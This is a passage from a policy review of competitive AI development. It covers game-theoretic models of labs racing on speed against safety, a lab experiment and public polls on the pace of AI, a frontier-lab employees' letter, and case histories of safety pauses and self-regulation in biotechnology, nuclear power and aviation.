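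The firms can tolerate a longer lag the further the hazard is above the lower cutoff. In the invented example, with a discount rate of 5 percent a year, they can sustain pacing with a lag of almost 12 years if the hazard is 3 percent, but only 1.1 years if it is 2.1 percent. AI companies' fortunes change much faster than in this example. If every rate were ten times as high, those lags would shrink to 14 months and about six weeks. Below the lower cutoff, no amount of visibility can sustain pacing.

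As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with almost as much access inside a company as an employee. The evaluator shortens the lag by making internal progress visible to rivals. This gives outside evaluation a purpose beyond checking safeguards, but the remedy works only if rivals learn how far each firm has come.

Cooperation between firms does not necessarily maximize safety. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns advancing beyond the threshold, and both do better than they would by pacing. Firms left to agree among themselves could settle on a similar arrangement.

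### How much slower three labs would go together

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan puts three competing laboratories into the takeoff model of the previous section. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of both rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

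Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff. When all the labs slow down together, each lab's chance of winning the prize stays the same. The only loss from delay is then the discounting of future profits, at 0.25 percent a month, so the rule keeps slowing the labs as long as another month lowers cumulative hazard by more than 0.0025.

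A racing lab asks for much more before it will accept a month of delay:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 8.25%

The first term is three times the discount rate because two thirds of the benefit of the lab's delay goes to its rivals. The second is the value of the better odds that come from arriving a month earlier against two rivals, when the prize is half of what is at stake. Gan works out what happens if either of these forces is absent:

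| Case | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only: each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Shared hazard only: speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

(The 37 months follow from the delay formula in the previous section.)

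The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or labs' neglect of the hazard they add is removed first. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of those points, or 91 percent. If labs first start to count all the hazard they add, risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total fall. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a lab that ignores most of the hazard is also more willing to take risks for the prize. The contest isn't always the larger cause. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, its share is 69 percent when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second, an average of 44 percent.

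The 18 months are an input to this comparison. Gan chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that three racing labs would pick the assumed 50 percent research share. The calculation shows how strong the competition must be to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that the competition is that strong. The 69 months are an extreme case in which research nearly stops under the common rule, and the labs finish only because computing power grows about 3,000-fold in the meantime. The rule does not account for foreign rivals or what customers lose by waiting. If the delay is limited to a year, the chance of catastrophe under a common rule is still 47 percent.

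More competitors make this race faster. Two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into research and run a 53 percent risk, while four put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and run an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that the labs share a fixed amount of hazard. If each new lab brings its own hazard, a lab may respond to extra competitors by slowing down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn studied the effect of dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers. Gan reports their finding that this shifts resources toward speed, which also makes the race more dangerous in their model.

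These calculations don't quite make a case for mergers, because they all leave out the higher prices and concentrated power that a merger can bring. A common rule raises a related problem, because competition law restricts agreements among rivals. Gan suggests that the law could treat standards for the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output.

### One lab's restraint, audits and open publication

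If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If the lab cuts only to 10 percent, it achieves 30 percent of the gain that would come from all three doing so. In both cases, one lab acting alone delivers a little under a third of the benefit, because the other two frontiers remain nearly as dangerous as before.

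An agreement among all three labs to adopt the common share would not last without a binding rule to change their incentives. At that slow pace, each lab would gain by speeding up again, because the hazard it would add is far too small to outweigh its better chance of the prize.

Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Auditors might get companies to spend more on safety, so Gan asks what would happen if every lab had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research instead of 5 percent. The labs would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the computing power from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, it would be 4.1 percent.

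A fall of 21 percentage points is still well worth having, and is larger than one lab achieves by almost stopping its research. But the extra safety work doesn't slow the race, because a lab gains as much as before from arriving first. Most of the drop to 4.1 percent comes from the limit on speed, because the common rule gives 5.8 percent even with the usual safety share. The model also leaves out how well audits work, so an audit that persuaded a company to withhold a dangerous AI system could have a larger effect than these figures show.

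If every lab publishes each capability finding immediately, they all work from one shared frontier. No lab can get ahead, which removes the contest. Each lab's research also speeds up everyone's development, so a lab can no longer gain from speed without facing all the hazard its research adds. In equilibrium, even without a regulator, average research falls to 0.06 percent, the same level as under the common rule.

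Gan calls this an ideal form of open source, and actual releases are far from it. A company that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and it can keep some findings private. Foreign rivals also read publications. The model covers only loss of control, so the result does not account for people who would use published findings to cause harm. Publishing the weights of a finished AI model while keeping the research secret would do little to remove the contest.

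A leader could instead share selectively. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard agrees to stay out of one dangerous technology and the leader gives it other technical discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supports a similar exchange in nuclear technology. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the leader has an incentive to offer such a pact unless the two are too close in capability.

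### Whether developers spend cheaper safety on speed

A competing developer can use an improvement in safety engineering to go faster, and Gan models how much this reduces the safety gain. If labs kept capability research at its old share of 50 percent, a 25 percent increase in the productivity of safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent. In the model, they raise that share to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. Most of the gain remains, so on these numbers the effect makes safety engineering less valuable but is not a reason to reject it.

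*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that riskier choices by competitors can more than cancel the gain from safety improvements. In the model, two states compete to deploy a military technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a powerful version, or deploy a less powerful one that it understands better. Safety improvements make every version less dangerous but also tempt a state to choose a riskier one, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation.

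Suppose a cautious version of a technology carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and a powerful version carries 40 percent, and a state will use the powerful one only if its risk is below 25 percent. Researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 20 percent. The state switches, and the risk it runs doubles from 10 to 20 percent. If researchers cut the powerful version's risk to 8 percent, everyone is safer than at the start. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that further improvements always help once the technology is safe enough. That point comes earlier between bitter enemies, because they were going to use the dangerous version anyway.

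Jensen and colleagues examined a related question, how safety responds to the price of computing power. Developers in their model buy it and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves the chance of winning but can make a system harder to keep safe. When identical developers face a lower price, the chance of a safe outcome rises only if

*α* > *θ* × *β*

where *α* now measures how strongly safety responds to computing power spent on it, *β* does the same for performance, and *θ* is the percentage loss of safety from 1 percent more performance. With *α* and *β* both 0.5, a developer that doubles its spending on each improves its odds of avoiding disaster by 19 percent if *θ* is 0.5, but worsens them by 29 percent if *θ* is 2. Computing power has become cheaper for decades, so the answer matters even if no government intervenes.

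This result concerns computing power that developers can use for either performance or safety. A method that reduces only the resources needed for safety could have a different effect. The result suggests that engineers should aim for techniques that weaken the conflict between performance and safety, because these lower *θ* and so make growth in computing power more likely to help.

Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidies. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because competitors can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can be careful. However, such a large lead would give one company a great deal of power. A small subsidy can increase risk, even when it goes to a developer who takes safety somewhat more seriously, because the competitor may neglect safety to keep up. These results come from computing equilibria for many parameter values, not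 from a general proof.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the effect of safety engineering depends on what the engineers improve. In the earlier example, the hazard above the threshold is 3 percent a year, and the two firms can pace without risk. A safeguard that halves the hazard to 1.5 percent makes it less dangerous to run ahead of safety. The hazard is then below the lower cutoff, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that were pacing now race at a risk they had avoided. If engineers instead raise the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.8 and 2 percent. The hazard of 3 percent is now above both, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress supports restraint because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

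### Where the models disagree

The models differ most in what developers can do after their first choice.

| Model | Can developers respond to each other? | Whose AI can cause the disaster? | Where safety comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | The winner's | Each team gives up speed for it |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, at any time | The leader's | A threshold that rises at a fixed rate |
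| Gan | No, each lab keeps one research share | Any lab's | Knowledge that builds up over time |
| Jensen and colleagues | No | Any developer's, or only the winner's | Computing power spent on it |
| Stafford and colleagues | Yes, in each period | That of whoever deploys | Knowledge that arrives at random |

This difference explains most of the disagreement about transparency. In Armstrong's model, information makes the race more dangerous because a team can use it only to judge how much safety to give up. Firms that can respond to each other can also use information to detect a broken promise, which is why Fudenberg and Koh favour openness. But openness can help even in a single round. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Emery-Xu and co-authors in which revealing capabilities usually lowers risk, except where competition is fierce and neglecting safety almost guarantees winning. Policymakers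 who want evaluators to publish their findings should therefore also give companies some way to respond when a rival speeds up. Otherwise, companies may learn only how close the race is.

The value of one company's restraint depends on whether its rivals can respond to it. In Gan's model, labs commit to a research share for the whole takeoff period, so a lab that slows down can't win any later concession from the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can slow down and wait for its rival, and the rival can then join it. Real companies revise their plans every few months and watch each other closely, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better. But that model has only two firms, and each additional firm might decline to follow.

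Armstrong and colleagues find that a large lead makes the winner safer, which would favour helping the leader stay ahead. Stafford and colleagues find that this depends on the laggard. A laggard that is weak or doesn't greatly mind losing waits, which leaves the leader free to be careful. A capable laggard that strongly fears losing may deploy early, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning, and may push the leader into taking risks too. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. Measures that widen a lead, such as export controls on chips, could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on how far behind the laggard already is and how much it fears losing.

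## Experiments and surveys on choosing speed or safety

In several models of competing developers, each developer reacts to its rivals and may take more risk when it falls behind. Experiments can test whether people behave this way, though few deal with technology races. Surveys are much more common, but they mostly record what people want companies and governments to do.

### A race between paired players

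Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of online participants play two companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine. Players could see each other's past choices, earnings and progress.

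The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. Only the winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. A winner in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

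These rules give the following average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair of players did far better if both always chose Safe. But a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that one choice carried a 10 percent risk of a setback and raised a player's average earnings from 59 points to about 99.

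### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. A winner who chose Unsafe at that rate had a one in three chance of losing everything in the 60 percent group and a one in two chance in the 90 percent group.

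The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after players had not behaved as the original model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk. The comparison is also weaker because the groups played months apart, and 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

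Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. (They had recruited 471 people, but many ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.) The clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. In one regression, the odds of an Unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. A player who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe would then have a 70 percent chance.

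The link is weaker in a separate analysis that allows each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. For a player who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice then multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe next by 1.3 instead of 1.9, and the estimate narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the pattern may therefore come from pairs who played Unsafe throughout, rather than from reactions to the previous round.

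The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely significant if the regression accounts for players' first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant if it doesn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again. The effect of position is hard to isolate because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so those in front are partly the people most inclined to choose it.

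Fernández Domingos and Han did not preregister these later analyses, and they warn against treating the links as causal. They also built a model in which players copy successful strategies, and it reproduces the broad pattern across the three risk levels. But they chose the model's strategies after seeing the data, so the match adds little independent support.

### From players to companies

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. Testing this would require some players to develop the technology alone, or for a prize that did not depend on being first.

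The stakes were also small. Players received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more. An AI company risks billions, and it decides through managers, boards and investors who have to think about the law and the company's reputation.

The experiment differs most from the models in who gets hurt. The setback never harmed the losing player or anyone outside the game. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player whose rival always chose Unsafe could do better by losing narrowly. Choosing Safe once and Unsafe afterwards earned about 17 points on average, compared with 7 for a tie. Losing would not protect a company this way in a race where one company's disaster destroys them all. People might be more careful when others could be harmed, or less careful when others bear part of the harm, and the experiment can't show which.

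Earlier contest experiments bear more directly on the effect of competition. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, participants often took greater risks when it improved their relative performance, when they were unlikely to win, or when more of the reward went to the winner. The effect varied with gender, past results and the details of the contest. Few of these studies involved repeated technology races, although Zizzo ran a patent-race experiment in 2002. In repeated prisoner's dilemma games, each player gains by betraying a partner, but both do better if they cooperate. Many people in these games copy their partner's last move, and their appetite for risk only weakly predicts whether they cooperate.

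The evidence that players tend to follow a rival is therefore broader than the evidence for an effect of falling behind. This tendency could also help restraint spread, since players were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had. But they could see each rival's choice as soon as the round ended, whereas AI companies can hide their internal progress.

### What Americans say about the pace

When pollsters ask about the speed of AI without mentioning any trade-off, the answers are fairly consistent. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow, and 16 percent were not sure. In an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast,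 poll finds* (2026), 64 percent said "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow".

Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even at the cost of slower progress in AI. Only 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if it meant reducing those rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Interviews with the nationally representative sample ran from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026).

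The wording probably favoured the first option. "Maintain" suggests that suitable rules already exist, and "reducing" makes faster development sound like a loss of protection. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so someone who cared only about privacy could choose the first option without having a view on frontier AI. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

The two organisations surveyed 3,152 adults again in June 2026, but the summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers use, trust and training and has no new figure for this tradeoff. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) comes closest to a repeat. In February 2026, Change Research asked 1,741 registered voters about a harsher tradeoff, in which safety rules might mean falling behind China, and most still chose the rules.

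Support for self-regulation depends on whether companies write their rules separately or together. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 16 percent thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules, but 53 percent wanted companies to create shared rules, about as many as wanted the government to create them (54 percent). Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. 72 percent wanted independent experts to do the testing before release, and 37 percent wanted each company to do it.

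### How the options change the answers

In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 61 percent chose a part of government to oversee AI: state governments (26 percent), Congress (24 percent) or the president (11 percent). The technology industry had 28 percent, more than any one of these three options. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24.

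The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group, but its poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 is useful here because it paired the same policies in different ways:

| Options offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

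A campaigner could cite the last row to claim that most voters want a ban, and an opponent could cite the middle row to claim that only a fifth do. The two questions may not have described identical bans, but most of the difference probably comes from the alternative offered. Similarly, support in the poll for banning data centres locally fell from 57 to 38 percent when the AI Policy Institute offered safety standards as an alternative.

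When a survey asks about one policy at a time, majorities can support policies that conflict. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that also funded Han's work on the race experiment, found that nearly three quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. Some people must have supported both, and these figures don't show which they prefer.

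Reminding people of a rival also changes some minds. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same question before and after raising the possibility that China could lead in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent, but 50 percent still preferred limits.

### Supporting a slowdown and paying for one

In the Gallup survey, 79 percent of adults said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80 percent had chosen rules over speed, at least 59 percent must have given both answers. They may expect America to keep its lead despite the rules, or they may not have thought about what they would do if it couldn't. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026, similarly reports that people wanted to slow AI down without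 stopping it, but that most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, support was lower when the question mentioned slowing directly. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 percent of 1,277 adults thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of other countries, but only 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing. Thirteen percent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

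These answers required no sacrifice from the respondents. When pollsters mention a drawback of slowing down, it is usually a general one, such as slower progress or a smaller lead over China. For an individual, a slowdown could mean waiting longer for a medical treatment or losing a job that depends on AI investment. A better test would give people a specific delay or price and vary it to see when support disappears. In the race experiment, choosing Safe cost players money and often the prize, and they chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. The polls and the experiment involved different people making different decisions, so we can't use the two results to measure the gap between what people say and what they do. They are still a reason not to assume that a large majority in a poll would accept the drawbacks of a slowdown.

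### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The copy from 29 July lists 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. The count had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison.

The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, argues that this wording allowed people to sign even if they thought it was too early to intervene.

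The signatories' views differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down the race. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

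People chose whether to sign, so the number of signatories does not show what share of employees agree. A copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) on 28 July has 1,134 names or anonymous entries. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic and 191 from Google, which is a far larger company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such support from an employer probably made signing easier, although 267 people still signed anonymously.

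Luisa Rodriguez (2026) said in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "the people building AI want to slow down". The letter is too weak to support that claim. It is better evidence that more than a thousand insiders endorsed the view that competitive pressure keeps each company from slowing down alone. The letter might also change what companies expect of one another, but the signatories did not promise to slow down if others did, and most of them don't set their company's pace.

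## Case histories of pauses and self-policing in other technologies

Four American cases of safety pauses and self-policing are documented well enough to compare. Biologists paused some of their own genetic engineering research in 1974. The federal government stopped funding some virus research in 2014, and did so again in 2025. Nuclear utilities began inspecting one another after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Boeing did much of the safety certification of its own 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed.

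### Recombinant DNA

By 1973, biologists could join DNA from different organisms and multiply it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying, for example, tumour virus genes might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group of scientists at MIT, and in July they published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to hold off until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and as "universally observed", although many scientists had protested.

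According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, Berg's group wanted a moratorium on only the most dangerous experiments, such as giving bacteria antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. Much of the other work could continue.

The pause was also short. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, seven months after the letter. The scientists agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, up to sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned many of these principles into rules, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants, but they did not bind private companies.

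On the day the NIH issued the rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. Scientists therefore had good reason to think if their own rules looked lax, outsiders would impose harsher ones.

The NIH relaxed the rules as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear. This took longer than necessary because the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revising them, and the NIH began relaxing them rapidly only in the early 1980s. The whole episode probably delayed the research by two or three years at most. Since the moratorium lasted only seven months, the slow revision of the rules may well have caused more of that delay than the moratorium did.

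The safety record was excellent, but it is weak evidence that the precautions prevented anything, because the experiments may have been harmless anyway. The case shows that scientists in a new field can stop when colleagues ask them to. Most of them had little money at stake, though this was changing quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976. In 1977, a San Francisco laboratory that was racing Harvard to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and had to repeat the work with an approved one.

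### Gain-of-function virology

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other pathogen a new ability, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Researchers do this partly to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011, two laboratories reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause, but it lasted about a year.

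The government started the next pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories had a series of accidents with anthrax and bird flu that year, none of them in gain-of-function experiments. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause at first halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began to review risky proposals before funding them.

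A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the meantime, agencies had to suspend funding for research that might qualify as dangerous. The deadline passed in September without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing it. The White House released the policy on 28 July 2026 (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*), almost eleven months late.

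The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if it could seriously harm society. Research with only the potential for such an outcome needs a favourable review by an independent body. Researchers first assess their own projects, and their institutions certify the assessments. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declare harmless, and a false declaration can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years.

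The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies issue their guidance and set up the reviews. They have 180 days from 20 July 2026, so an interim measure meant to last about four months could last 20. The policy also leaves a large gap because it does not ban privately funded research, and the government concedes that stopping such work would take further legislation. Purely computational research, including software that designs new organisms, is still allowed unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

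Nobody can tell from the record whether these pauses made anyone safer. If the halted work had carried a 1 percent chance per year of starting an outbreak, a three-year pause would have had about a 3 percent chance of preventing one and a 97 percent chance of making no visible difference. The drawbacks are easier to see, at least for people in the field. Infectious disease experts said in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the new restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

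### Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the utilities that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another. The main study of what followed is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews. Rees describes safety practice before the accident as appalling, and what came after as a transformation in safety and a surprising success for self-regulation.

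An INPO team, which includes engineers from other companies' plants, watches operators at work for a week or two, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, and grades the plant. The grades aren't public, but INPO has announced them at meetings of the utilities' chief executives, which embarrassed those whose plants had done badly. Utilities also had a financial reason to seek good grades, because their mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered the grades when setting premiums.

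Utilities also had a direct interest in each other's safety. Under federal law, every reactor owner must contribute if the damages from one accident exceed the plant's own insurance. Another meltdown anywhere could also have turned the public and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, against all of them. Rees's title describes them as hostages of each other. Because most had a local monopoly on electricity, they could teach each other to run reactors more safely without losing customers.

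Peer pressure still had limits. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the regulator, the NRC, found operators asleep on duty and shut it down in 1987. The owner's top executives left only after the shutdown, when INPO told the board that management was at fault.

Safety did improve. The typical American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to about one in 1990. INPO's share of the credit is harder to determine, because the government acted at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more regulation and stricter enforcement after the accident, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits NRC reforms with helping to make the industry relatively safe. INPO and the NRC both oversaw every plant, so there are no plants with only one of them to compare. Even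 together, they missed some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

The accident also made the country less willing to build new reactors, though existing ones kept operating. INPO's members were therefore learning to run a fairly fixed set of reactors rather than competing to build a more powerful one every few months.

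### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new aircraft model, but it delegates some of the safety checking to the manufacturer under a programme that Good Morning America describes as mandated by Congress. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives examined designs on the FAA's behalf while remaining on the company's payroll.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the aircraft to Airbus's launch of the A320neo in December 2010. Airbus promised that the new jet would use up to 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had planned to design a new small aircraft, but in the spring of 2011 American Airlines warned that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. Within months, Boeing decided to put new engines on the existing 737 instead. An industry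 analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

The larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. In 2013 the company decided not to present MCAS as a new function, because doing so could mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed, and the committee's staff found no evidence that the FAA was told. Boeing also did not disclose a simulator test in which its own pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, compared with the four seconds that federal guidelines assume.

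In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied reported "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. That year, one representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS. The concerns never reached the FAA, and these two problems became the core causes of both crashes.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia after a bad sensor reading set off MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, more than 20 times. All 189 people on board died. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 and killed 157 people. China, the European Union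 and Canada, among others, grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to use two sensors.

Democratic staff wrote the House report with hindsight, but an official audit supports its main finding about delegation. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the auditors also found that the delegation programme did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough of the company.

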